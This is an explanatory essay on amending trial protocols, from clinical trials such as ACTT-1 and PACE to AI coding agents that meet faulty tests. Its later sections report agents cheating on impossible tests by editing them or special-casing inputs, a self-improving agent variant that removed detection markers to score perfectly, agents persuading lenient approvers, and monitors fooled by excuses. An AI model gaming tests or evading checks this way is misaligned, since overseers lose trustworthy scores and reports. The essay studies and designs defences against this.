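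When the drug did work, picking the most favourable analysis exaggerated its effect by 61% on the scale the researchers used. An average reduction of about 12% in the rate of events would look like about 18%. Locking the outcome but leaving the other choices open reduced the exaggeration to 20%.

The informed investigators in this simulation are a worst case, since few people would run all 72 analyses and take the best. The blind ones are idealised too, because they chose at random. Real investigators change their plans for a reason, and sometimes the reason comes from the trial's own data. The researchers left the study of such changes to later work. They also note that a blind change can still be bad, for example if the new question is unimportant or the trial is too small to answer it.

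### What an audit of 181 Australian trials found

Three of the same researchers then looked for both kinds of change in practice. *Changes to design and analysis elements of research plans* (Coskinas, Simes and Martin, 2022) examined 181 trials that were entered in the Australian and New Zealand registry between 2007 and 2013 and whose main results had been published. The researchers obtained protocols or similar documents for 124 trials. Of these, 46 were public, and investigators provided the other 78 on request. For each trial, the researchers compared six features with the published paper, including the primary outcome, the sample size and the method of analysis.

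Based on the documents alone, 111 of the 124 trials (90%) had clearly or probably changed at least one feature. According to the documents, the change was blind in 6 of these trials and not blind in 4. For the other 101, the documents didn't contain enough information to tell whether the change was blind.

The team then wrote to the investigators and found that some apparent changes were not changes, while others remained uncertain. The number of trials with a confirmed change fell to 78 of the 124 (63%). In 61 of the 78, the investigators had made their changes without knowing the results by treatment group. The other 17, about 14% of the 124, did not meet this standard. Coskinas and colleagues conclude that most trials had no illegitimate changes.

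This is more reassuring than the studies of silent outcome switching, but it relies on the investigators' answers, which the team accepted without question. Most of the investigators who replied in the Danish study were wrong about their own unreported outcomes, so some of the Australian answers may be wrong too. It is safer to conclude that most of the changes could be explained innocently, but that hardly anyone had written the explanation down.

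The method of analysis changed most often. It differed in 70% of the 118 trials that had changed or might have, compared with 51% for sample size, 50% for the rules on who could join and 44% for the primary outcome. Many of the differences concerned how to handle missing data or which patient characteristics to adjust for. These are the discretionary decisions discussed in the 2020 paper, and a more detailed protocol would have settled them in advance.

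Trials with a public protocol had about a fifth of the odds of having changed. Publication may discourage changes, but careful investigators may also be more willing to publish, and some published protocols may already have included earlier changes. Coskinas and colleagues recommend putting every version of a protocol in a public registry. They also want protocols to state in advance how the trial will handle foreseeable problems, such as too few recruits.

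### The committee that sees the results

Somebody has to look at the results during a trial of a drug for a dangerous disease, because it would be wrong to keep giving patients a placebo after the drug has clearly been shown to work, or to keep giving them a drug that is killing them. But anyone who has seen the results is no longer fit to change the rules, so trials give the two jobs to different people.

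The data monitoring committee receives each group's results at set intervals. E9 describes its task as recommending whether to continue, modify or stop the trial. The sponsor makes the decision, usually through a steering committee, which can also change the outcomes being measured or the sample size. The steering committee and the investigators see only results pooled across all participants. After each meeting, they learn the monitoring committee's recommendation but not the results behind it. The monitoring committee keeps minutes, including the interim results it saw, and outsiders can review them once the trial is over.

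The heart trial that added a second main outcome when few patients were dying followed this division, but the separation is not perfect. The EQUATOR Network notes that some monitoring committees can recommend changes to the protocol after seeing unblinded results. Such a recommendation reveals something about the results to the steering committee, even if it never sees the data. If a monitoring committee suggested making headaches the main outcome of the blood pressure trial, the steering committee could guess that headaches differed between the treatment groups.

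Combined figures can also hint at how well the drug works. Suppose blood pressure has fallen by an average of 9 points across two groups of equal size, and earlier trials suggest that people on a placebo improve by about 4. The drug group must then have improved by about 14, since (4 + 14) ÷ 2 = 9. The estimate is rough because the placebo figure is a guess, but a steering committee that sees the combined average for the main outcome knows more about the drug's effect than it may admit to itself. Combined figures for recruitment or missed visits are much safer.

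Sometimes a company's own staff do the monitoring. E9 permits this but calls for written procedures, minutes and strict limits on who learns the results. An outside committee is easier to trust because its members gain nothing from a favourable result and do not help run the trial.

### Why repeated looks need stricter thresholds

Even a committee that never changes a rule can produce a false success if it checks the data often and stops at the first good result. If the trial uses the ordinary 5% threshold every time, the risk grows with each check.

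| Looks at the data | Chance that a useless drug passes at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

These figures assume that the looks are evenly spaced. They are lower than the earlier formula for separate outcomes would give, because each look includes the data from the previous ones. Take two looks, one after half of the participants and one at the end. Statisticians express the difference between the groups as a z-score, the number of standard errors by which it departs from zero, and a result passes at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If z₁ is the score from the first half and z′ the score from the second half alone, the final score is:

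z₂ = (z₁ + z′) ÷ √2

Half of the variation in z₂ therefore comes from z₁, which gives the two scores a correlation of 0.71. The chance of at least one false success is then 8.3%, compared with 9.75% if the scores were independent.

To bring the total back to 5%, the trial needs a stricter threshold at one or both looks. The method of Stuart Pocock, a British statistician, uses the same threshold every time, which is 2.18 for two looks. The method of Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, two American statisticians, is very strict at the start and relaxes towards the end. For look k of K it sets the threshold at:

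C × √(K ÷ k)

The constant C depends on the number of looks. It is 1.98 for two looks, so the first threshold is 1.98 × √2, or about 2.80, and the final one is 1.98. The table shows both methods for a trial with five looks.

| Look | O'Brien-Fleming | Pocock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 2.41 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 2.41 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 2.41 |

If a trial with five looks ends with a z-score of 2.2, it succeeds under O'Brien-Fleming but fails under Pocock. Pocock's method has a stricter final test but makes it easier to stop early. Many trials use O'Brien-Fleming because an early result rests on few participants and should have to be overwhelming, and because the final test is hardly stricter than it would be without early looks.

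The thresholds work only if the investigators choose the method before they see results. Otherwise they could pick Pocock after a strong first look and O'Brien-Fleming after a weak one. A method called alpha spending allows more flexibility in the number of looks. The protocol fixes how much of the 5% risk the trial may have used by the time a given share of the data is in, so the committee can meet a month early or late without invalidating the calculation. If a trial needs an unplanned look, E9 says an amendment should describe it before anyone sees the comparison. E9 also notes that trials generally require less evidence to stop for harm than for success.

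A trial that stops early because its interim results look strong tends to overestimate the effect, since chance has usually inflated those results. Stricter stopping thresholds do not correct this. Stopping early also leaves less information about side effects, especially those that take time to appear.

### Changes written into the plan

Stopping early is the simplest example of an adaptive design, in which the protocol specifies before the trial starts what may change and on what evidence. A trial might begin with two doses and drop the less promising one halfway, or enroll more patients if the early effect is smaller than expected. Because these changes are already in the plan, nobody has to invent a rule after seeing the data.

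ICH's draft guideline for such trials, published in the US by FDA as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), covers only changes planned before the trial begins. It does not cover an amendment that a monitoring committee proposes after surprising results, however good the reasons for it.

Even a planned change can raise the rate of false successes. According to the draft, choosing a new sample size from the early treatment effect and then applying the ordinary test can more than double that rate. Investigators need a test that accounts for the adaptation. Under the draft, they should also justify each adaptation and keep the number of adaptations small in trials meant to confirm that a drug works.

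A planned change can also reveal the results it was based on. If the protocol gives an exact formula for turning the early effect into a new sample size, anyone who knows the formula and the new size can calculate the effect. The draft offers three remedies. The rule can allow only two or three possible sizes, so that each one fits a wide range of results. The details can go into a confidential appendix that the people running the trial don't see. Hospitals can be told only that recruitment has not yet reached its target.

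A committee may have good reason to depart from a planned rule. The draft describes a trial that will continue with whichever of two doses works better. At the halfway point the doses work equally well, but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. A committee bound by the rule might still have to choose the higher dose. The draft therefore recommends statistical methods that remain valid if the committee departs from the rule, and a protocol that lists the likely reasons for doing so. If a method depends on strict adherence, the protocol should state that.

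ICH endorsed the draft of E20 for public comment in June 2025. In February 2026, RAPS's *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20* reported industry comments, including a complaint that many of the draft's requirements apply equally to ordinary trials. ICH did not finalise the guideline at its June 2026 assembly. *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports only the adoption of an annex to E6(R3), and E20 is not among the other guidelines it lists as having advanced. The next assembly was due in November 2026, so the wording may have changed since.

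### ACTT-1: a new primary outcome after 72 patients

Planned adaptations helped little in February 2020, when the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases began testing the antiviral drug remdesivir against Covid-19. Doctors had known about the disease for only about two months. The trial, called ACTT-1, randomly assigned hospital patients to remdesivir or a placebo. Its primary outcome was the patient's condition on day 15, rated on an eight-point scale from "well and at home" to "dead".

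Reports from outside the trial soon suggested that the illness often lasted longer than the designers had assumed. A comparison on day 15 could miss a real benefit, because many patients in both groups would still be ill. On 22 March, the trial's statisticians proposed replacing the outcome with the time a patient took to recover, counted up to day 29. By then, 72 of the eventual 1,062 patients had joined. According to the trial's final report, by Beigel and colleagues (2020) in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the statisticians knew neither the treatment assignments nor the outcome data. The amendment became final on 2 April.

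When the institute announced a positive result at the end of April, some commentators were suspicious of the new outcome. The case resembled outcome switching, because a government agency had changed its main measure weeks before reporting success. The published account addresses this concern by identifying who proposed the change and giving the date, the number of patients enrolled and the outside evidence that prompted it.

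The investigators also kept the original outcome as the key secondary outcome and reported it. Patients on remdesivir recovered in a median of 10 days, compared with 15 on the placebo. On the original day-15 scale, their odds of being in a better condition were 1.5 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 1.9. The trial would have succeeded on either measure. It did not show a clear effect on deaths, which were not the primary outcome in either version.

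### PACE: disputed criteria for recovery

The PACE trial compared treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, also called ME/CFS, in 641 British patients. All received specialist medical care, and three of the four groups also received a therapy. One group had cognitive behavioural therapy, one had graded exercise therapy, which increases activity step by step, and one had pacing, which teaches patients to stay within their limits. Patients and therapists necessarily knew which treatment was being given, and the main outcomes were the patients' own ratings of their fatigue and physical function.

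The protocol, published in 2007, defined recovery as meeting all four of its criteria. In 2013, White and colleagues reported recovery rates based on looser versions of all four in *Psychological Medicine*.

| Criterion | 2007 protocol | 2013 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Physical function, from 0 to 100 | At least 85 | At least 60 |
| Fatigue questionnaire | At most 3 out of 11 | At most 18 out of 33, with a different scoring method |
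| Patient's view of the overall change | "Very much better" | "Very much better" or "much better" |
| Diagnosis | Meets none of three definitions of the illness | No longer meets one definition, as the trial applied it |

White and colleagues found that 22% of patients recovered with either cognitive behavioural therapy or graded exercise, compared with 7% of those who had medical care alone. A patient requested the data, and after a legal dispute a tribunal ordered the investigators' university to release them in 2016. Wilshire and colleagues, a group of critics that included patients, then applied the original definition of recovery.

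| Treatment, in addition to medical care | Recovered, 2013 criteria | Recovered, 2007 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 22% | 7% |
| Graded exercise therapy | 22% | 4% |
| Pacing | 8% | 2% |
| None | 7% | 3% |

Under the 2007 criteria, the differences between the two favoured therapies and medical care alone were no longer statistically significant.

The investigators defend the new criteria on four grounds. Medicine has no agreed definition of recovery from this illness. They argue that the old threshold for physical function was too demanding, because about half of the working-age population would have failed it. They also say they settled the new definition before analysing recovery, so they could not have chosen it for its result. And with only about 160 patients in each group, a very strict definition leaves so few recoveries that the trial could easily miss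 a real difference.

The critics answer that a score of 60 is far too low. Patients could enter the trial with a score of 65, so someone could get worse and still meet that part of the definition. The investigators had derived 60 by subtracting one standard deviation from the population average. Wilshire and colleagues object that this works poorly for a measure on which most healthy people score near the top and a minority of ill and elderly people pull the average down. They also object that the change came too late. The main results had appeared in *The Lancet* in 2011, two years before the recovery paper, and because the trial was not blinded, staff could form an impression of how each group was doing long before any formal analysis.

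Critics also dispute a change to PACE's primary outcomes. The investigators had planned to count the patients who improved, but compared average scores instead. They say the trial's steering committee approved this before anyone examined the results by group. When they later applied the original measure, about 20% of patients had improved with each of the two favoured therapies and 10% with medical care alone. The critics found that these differences were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. This change is easier to defend than the change to the recovery criteria, because a committee approved it at a known stage of the trial.

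Some of the investigators' reasons for redefining recovery may be sound. A threshold that half of working adults fail would be a strange test of health, although the critics dispute that figure too. But the timing matters more here than in ACTT-1, because the choice of definition decides whether the therapies appear to work. ACTT-1 also reported the old outcome in the same paper, so readers could check the result against it. For PACE, that comparison took three years and a court order, when a second column in the 2013 paper would have shown how much the result depended on the new criteria.

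## What would a sound amendment procedure for an agent look like?

Trial investigators who find a fault in their protocol can ask a committee to change it, but an agent that finds a fault in its tests usually has nobody to ask. Faulty tests are common. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, in which software engineers judged 249 (34%) to be broken. A separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27%). Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details missing from the task description. Others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass.

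Careful review beforehand helps but doesn't catch everything. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, three experts independently checked each of 1,699 problems in 2024 to select the benchmark's final 500, and some faulty tests still got through.

An agent that encounters a faulty test can submit correct work and fail, cheat to pass, or report the fault. A write lock on the tests doesn't make reporting more likely, and it prevents the agent from fixing the fault.

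### Tests that no honest solution can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents cheat in this position. They had a language model alter the tests in existing programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written description. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. For example, a function that should return 2 for a certain input has to return 3 to pass. In the "conflicting" version, the test file requires both answers for the same input. Either way, a program that follows the description fails, so any pass counts as cheating.

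The benchmark has 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, each in both versions. For the repairs, the researchers confirmed that the original developers' fix failed the altered tests. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. But the instructions told them not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed.

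| Model | Tasks | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Software repairs, one-off | 76% |
| GPT-5 | Software repairs, conflicting | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Software repairs, conflicting | 50% |
| o3 | Software repairs, conflicting | 49% |
| o3 | Contest problems, conflicting | 33% |
| GPT-5 | Contest problems, one-off | 2.9% |
| GPT-5 | Contest problems, conflicting | 1% |

The eight models averaged 38% on the conflicting repairs. Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models also wrote code that recognised the test's input, redefined what "equal" meant, or counted how often the test had called a function to give a different answer the second time.

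Zhong and colleagues then changed the conditions one at a time.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Cheating fell to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, sound tasks |
| Make the tests read-only | Agents solved sound tasks about as well as before and could not edit tests, but could still cheat in their own code |
| Stricter instructions, contest problems | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%, and o3 from over 85% to 33% |
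| Stricter instructions, software repairs | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54%, and Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% |
| Option to stop and flag the fault, software repairs | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, and o3 from 49% to 12%, with much less effect on Opus 4.1 |

GPT-5 cheated in more than half of the software repair tasks, even though the strict instructions told it to stop and explain if a test was flawed. Without the flag option, the harness made agents complete a fixed number of turns and kept reporting that their submissions had failed, so even an honest agent could not stop early. Using the flag ended the run immediately, which may explain why it worked so much better than the instruction alone.

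ImpossibleBench also has accidental faults. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that the benchmark's alterations had broken the test file in 54 of 348 one-off repair tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones. Some of these files would not run. An agent that repaired such a file would be counted as cheating, so the published cheating rates for software repairs are less exact than they look. The 2026 team removed the same tasks for every model, which kept its comparison between models fair.

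The models in the original study are now old. *CheatBench* (2026) reports that current leading models still cheat often across many kinds of task. But some have improved on this problem. When Vaid gave Claude Opus 5.5 tasks from ImpossibleBench and showed it a teammate's successful cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

### Giving the agent a form to fill in

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested a more detailed way of reporting faults. Eight models each attempted the nine EvilGenie problems that have faulty tests, five times per problem in every condition.

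The agent could report a problem to a human reviewer by filling in a form with the type of problem, its analysis, what it had tried, and what the reviewer should look at. It got back a fixed receipt that did not reveal whether the report was right, so that it could not learn about hidden tests by filing speculative reports. In some conditions the agent also had a written policy that listed forbidden shortcuts.

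| Condition | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| No form or policy | 23.6% |
| Short instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| Form only | 15.0% |
| Policy only | 9.7% |
| Form and policy | 5.3% |

With both the form and the policy in place, six of the eight models stopped cheating, and two Gemini models accounted for all 19 remaining cases. In 15 of those, the agent had edited a test file, so a write lock would have prevented most of them. Agents solved 52.5% of problems, about the same as the 50.6% they solved without either measure.

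Of the 154 reports, 153 identified the actual fault, but agents had the form only on faulty problems. Gomez ran the sound problems without it, so we don't know how often an agent would blame a good test for its own mistake. The instructions also told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, which may partly explain the results.

Developers can also use training to encourage reporting. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* quotes OpenAI's plan to reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

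### A procedure in six steps

The procedure below combines ideas from the rules for clinical trials, the experiments on faulty tests and the records of a few AI projects. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. The agent files a request that names the faulty test or rule, quotes the part of the brief it contradicts, and gives evidence, such as an input for which the expected answer is wrong. The agent cannot apply the change. The old rule stays in force, and the agent moves on to other work or stops.
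2. Someone who has not seen how the change would affect the score approves, rejects or defers it. The harness removes scores from the request before passing it on.
3. If the approver agrees that there is a fault, they decide whether to repair or remove the test, and check whether other tests have the same fault.
4. The harness gives the changed setup a new version number and adds a dated entry to a log that the agent cannot edit. The entry gives the change, the reason, the approver's name and what results each person and agent involved had seen.
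5. The harness re-scores all earlier work under the new version, including the baseline and the attempts that the agent discarded.
6. The final report gives the scores under both versions.

Microsoft's *Spec amendment* describes something close to the first two steps for ordinary software development. An agent that finds a mismatch between the written specification and the code reports the original statement, what it observed, and how confident it is. The task pauses until a developer confirms, rejects or defers the change.

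A task with an open request should count as failed until the approver decides. If a request removed the task from the total, an agent could raise its average by filing requests against tasks it found hard. If the agent is right, the later re-scoring corrects the result, so it loses nothing.

Even with a blind approver, the process is not fully blind, because the agent usually knows which tests it failed. It can report faults in those tests and leave alone the ones that are too easy to pass, even if every report it files is true. For 9.4% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks, the fault OpenAI's engineers named most often was that the tests checked too little. An agent whose incomplete work passes such a test has no reason to report it. Someone should therefore audit the tests independently, starting with those the winning candidate passed.

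The amendment procedure is for correcting faults. For example, repairing a test that contradicts the brief makes it measure what the user asked for. Lowering the threshold or using another metric would change the question the test was meant to answer, so the person who set the task should decide whether to allow it, and any change should apply only to the next test.

### Re-scoring a result

Suppose a baseline program passes 31 of 50 tests and the agent's candidate passes 34. The agent appears to have gained 6 percentage points. A reviewer then confirms that three of the tests expect wrong answers and removes them. The baseline had passed none of the three, and the candidate had passed two.

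| Scoring | Baseline | Candidate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 tests | 31 of 50 (62.0%) | 34 of 50 (68.0%) | 6.0 points |
| The 47 sound tests | 31 of 47 (66.0%) | 32 of 47 (68.1%) | 2.1 points |
| Old baseline score, new candidate score | 31 of 50 (62.0%) | 32 of 47 (68.1%) | 6.1 points |

The gain falls from 6 points to 2. Those 2 points amount to a single test and could easily be luck. The last row shows the mistake of correcting only the candidate's score without re-scoring the baseline, which makes the gain appear unchanged by the amendment.

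If the success criterion was a gain of at least 5 points, the candidate succeeds under the old tests and fails under the new ones. The report should include both results and explain that the result from the corrected tests is the better measure. The candidate's code should also be inspected, because a correct program should not have passed two tests whose expected answers were wrong.

Repairing the tests could give a different result from removing them. Suppose the baseline passes all three once they expect the right answers, and scores 34 out of 50. The candidate still returns the old, wrong answers on two of them, passes only the third, and scores 33, so the baseline is now ahead. Both methods are defensible, so the approver has to choose between them before anyone sees the new scores.

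### Amendment records from AI projects

Several AI projects have published records of how they changed their plans. In every case below, the researchers reported on themselves, and nobody compared a project with such a record to one without it. The records are small examples of good practice, but they don't show how much the practice helps.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) studied AI agents that choose a research question, carry out the study and write the paper. After a pilot run, Fujimura recorded a SHA-256 hash of every file in the system and registered a plan for five further runs. The plan excluded the pilot and prohibited dropping or repeating a run because of its result.

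After seeing the results of three runs, Fujimura changed the plan to count the pilot as one of the five runs and cancelled the last planned run. The pilot used the same files, models and settings as the later runs, but its result was already known and the series ended one run early, so the paper reports the amendment as a deviation.

The paper gives results for every run, so readers can check whether the change made the system look better. Two outside AI models rated the papers on a ten-point scale. Including the pilot lowered their average ratings slightly, from 5.5 to 5.4 and from about 4.3 to 4.1, though nobody can know how the cancelled run would have turned out.

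The study also shows why someone other than the agent should compare the report with the plan. In the last run, the research agent had written a rule in advance for when its main result would count, but its draft presented the result without applying that rule. A second agent noticed this when it reviewed the draft and its records, and the final paper says that the effect "was not established".

One project compares how different prompts affect the code models write. Its *Pre-registration* page lists five amendments, all made in the preparatory stage, before the main experiment began. Each entry gives the discovery that prompted the change, the change itself, the reason the new design fits the hypothesis better, and, where relevant, a check that it works.

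The most important amendment replaced the list of code faults that judges would look for. In a trial sample, none of the original 11 kinds of fault appeared often enough to be useful, while all nine that the team tested from the new list did. If the team had made this swap after the main run, readers could reasonably have suspected it of picking the faults that gave a result. The dated log makes that much less likely, although the team had already learned something from the trial sample about how models write code.

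A free tool called *prereg* automates much of this record-keeping. It stores a hash of the plan and makes the file read-only. Any later change goes in a separate file, which has to identify the plan it amends, the sections affected, the reason, and what the researchers had seen. There are four levels:

- nothing run
- no results seen
- results not opened
- results seen

The tool accepts an amendment written after the results but labels it as such. If the project also keeps a ledger of its runs, the tool rejects an amendment that states a lower level than the ledger supports. It also sends the hash to an outside timestamp service, because whoever controls a project's files can rewrite its history. A timestamp can't show that the researchers hadn't run the experiment before they froze the plan.

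*prereg* also has a plug-in for the coding agent Claude Code that stops the agent from editing a frozen plan with its normal editing tools. The plug-in only reports changes made with shell commands, so it guards against mistakes but does not prevent deliberate workarounds.

Other projects have had to disclose less comfortable changes. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), a study of when agents stop searching, reports that the team widened one margin from −0.02 to −0.05 and added another amendment after a hypothesis failed. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark on Norwegian law, lists eight amendments and 13 deviations. The plan required the team to publish its list of models before it had any results, but it published the list only after completing the analysis. The team had saved a dated copy on its own computer, which outsiders have to take on trust.

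A project that lists many amendments can look worse than one that lists few, even if it was more careful. *Patching the Protocol* (2026) proposes classifying each repair by its type and by whether it came before or after the data. *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (2026), an engineering study, reports whether each of its 13 amendments came before or after the data. Readers can then ignore the harmless repairs and concentrate on those that someone made after seeing the affected results.

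### What differs from medicine

An evaluator that has saved an agent's work can apply both the old and new rules to the same files. Clinical investigators can't treat the same patients again under a corrected protocol, so ACTT-1 could report both its old and new outcomes only because staff had recorded the data for both.

The research group Epoch AI did this in January 2026 after it found two faulty problems in the hardest tier of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one fault was in the grader, so the group regraded the saved answers. The other was in the problem statement, so the models had answered the wrong question and had to try the corrected one.

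Epoch AI reran that problem only on models that had scored above 10%. A weaker model might have solved the corrected version, but with 48 problems in the set, skipping the rerun could have lowered its score by only about 2 points. The group then gave the benchmark a new version number and listed the changes with their date.

A larger revision followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the group corrected 12 of the hardest problems and removed 7; in the easier tiers, it corrected 123 and removed 5. The old version is still online, so readers can compare the two.

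Re-scoring is a less complete fix for a search like autoresearch, because the agent used the faulty score to decide what to keep and what to try next. The harness can re-score every saved version, which may show that the agent discarded the best one, but it can't recover the experiments the agent would have run with correct scores. When a fault affected many decisions, it is better to return to the last unaffected version and search again.

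Because re-scoring takes little effort, a team could also calculate the scores under several amendments and adopt the one that makes the agent look best. The approver should therefore decide before the harness computes any new scores, and the log should include both approved and rejected requests.

Agents can also file requests much faster than people can judge them, whereas a trial's ethics committee may see only a few amendments a year. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each one, for a total of 1,430 reviews on a single benchmark. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that updated scores would have to wait for a thorough human review. The corrected version came out a month later.

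An agent that works overnight can't wait a month for an answer, but reviewing its requests is often less work than it seems. The 154 reports in Gomez's experiment concerned only nine problems, so merging duplicates would leave at most nine tests to examine. The harness can also limit how many requests an agent may have open, which would encourage it to file the best-supported ones first.

### What a program could approve

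Some changes don't need a person to approve them. The main candidates are those that a fixed rule can check and that give the agent little room to improve its score.

| Change | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Rerun after a network failure or a crash of the harness | A program, for listed causes and up to a fixed number of reruns |
| Update to a library that the scorer loads | A program, if all saved work gets the same verdict as before; otherwise a person |
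| Repair or removal of a test | A person who has not seen the scores |
| Longer time limit or larger budget | A person, followed by new runs of both baseline and candidate |
| New goal, metric or threshold | The person who set the task, for the next test only |

Even reruns need limits, because an agent that gets a new attempt after every crash can discard a bad run by crashing it. The program should approve a rerun only if the failure began outside the agent's code. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), one part of an experiment failed four times. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers recorded that it would be the last. When that failed too, they reported the result as missing.

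In guidelines from March 2024, METR similarly allowed evaluators to fix bugs and repeat the affected runs, with a third party checking the transcripts. But it warned them not to use these fixes and reruns to lower the total score, because it worried that companies might hide what a dangerous model could do. When an agent is trying to get a high score, the risk is an inflated score, so the procedure should restrict reruns that could raise it.

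A program can also confirm some faults. If two tests require different outputs for the same input, as in the conflicting version of ImpossibleBench, no honest solution can pass both. Someone still has to decide which test is right.

### The approver as the weak point

Once the tests are locked, the agent's easiest way to change them may be to persuade the approver. In the example with 50 tests, suppose the agent's candidate broke five things that used to work, so it fails five tests that the baseline passes. The agent argues that these tests are faulty, and a lenient approver removes them. The baseline now passes 26 of 45 (57.8%) and the candidate 34 of 45 (75.6%).

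The apparent gain has grown from 6 points to almost 18, although the candidate is the same. Re-scoring the baseline exposed the false gain in the earlier example, but here it makes the false gain larger. If a request would remove a test that the baseline passes, the harness should therefore send that request to a second reviewer. It shouldn't reject such requests automatically, because a test can be unfair even if some program passes it. Many of the overly strict tests in SWE-bench Pro accept the original developers' solution but reject other correct ones.

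An AI could approve amendments quickly, but the evidence on its reliability is mixed. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, all of them short programs that broke an explicit rule. When Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating in the longer software repairs, the models caught only 42% to 65% of it. In one case, the task was to stop using an outdated setting, but the altered test required the program to prefer it. The agent followed the test, saying this preserved "backward compatibility", and the monitor accepted the excuse. Those monitors date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to fool, but an amendment request is itself a plausible argument for changing a test.

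A wrong approval can also affect other agents. Vaid found that adding a single accepted cheat to a shared record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Reversing the decision helped only partly, as 68% of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents still copied the cheat when the record included a line stating that an audit had overturned the acceptance. Admitting that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The harness should therefore announce a confirmed fault quickly and keep disputed solutions out of the shared record until someone has ruled on them.

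Designers can measure how lenient an approver is before relying on it. They can make some tests faulty, as Zhong and colleagues did, leave others sound, and submit equally persuasive requests to remove both kinds. An approver, human or model, that removes many of the sound tests is not ready for the job. Mixing a few of these requests into the ordinary queue would also show whether the approver becomes less careful as the number of requests grows.

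## What can stay locked when the agent's task is to rewrite its own harness?

In autoresearch, the agent improves a training script while the harness stays the same. A self-improving agent rewrites its own harness, including its prompts, tools, memory and working routine, so that the next version performs better. The underlying language model usually stays the same. Locking the whole harness against edits would make this impossible, so designers have to separate the code that the agent may rewrite from the code that judges the result.

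### Two systems that rewrite themselves

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is beneficial. Nobody can produce such proofs for ordinary software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and repeats four steps:

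1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the system solved 50% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, up from 20%, and 30.7% of tasks on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, up from 14.2%. Its changes to itself included a tool that replaces one passage instead of a whole file and a routine that makes several attempts and chooses the best. It could not change the archive or the rule for picking parents.

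The HyperAgents system (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, *Hyperagents*, 2026) can rewrite more of itself. One program contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself, so the system can also improve how it makes improvements. In some runs it wrote a tracker for the scores of earlier versions and a memory for lessons learned. The evaluator, the task data, the language model and the number of rounds stay outside the code it can edit. The rule for picking parent versions does too, except in one preliminary experiment.

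### The variant that removed the markers

A scorer can be out of the agent's reach and still depend on code that the agent is allowed to edit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long sessions, the model sometimes made up a tool call and its result and wrote both as ordinary text. For example, it might report that six tests had passed when it had run none.

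To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the record whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each variant attempted three tasks and received a score from 0 to 2, with higher scores for fewer imitations.

Variant 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes. It had replaced the markers with a different record format, against its instructions, so the detector found nothing even though the fault remained. Variant 96 scored 1.67 without replacing the markers, partly by removing imaginary tool calls from the output.

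Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agent. They report that such cheating was more frequent when they left the functions visible, but give no rates for the two conditions. Hiding the functions could not prevent this case, because the markers came from code that the agent was free to edit. The code that produces a scorer's evidence therefore needs the same write lock as the scorer. A proxy outside the agent's program, like the one in the Meta-Agent Challenge, could record each tool call no matter how the agent rewrites its own logging.

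### The harness tampering audit

One bad variant doesn't show how common the problem is. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) looked for similar edits in the published records of five systems. Its term "harness tampering" covers tampering with a verdict and also edits that break permission or record-keeping rules without raising a score.

They label each case by the function of the affected code:

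- Execution code sets up and runs a variant.
- Evaluation code turns its output into measurements or scores.
- Selection code decides which variants to keep.
- Recording code stores versions, results and decisions.
- Propagation code passes variants, memory or records on to later rounds.

A second label names the obligation that the edit violates. The violations in this table are illustrations.

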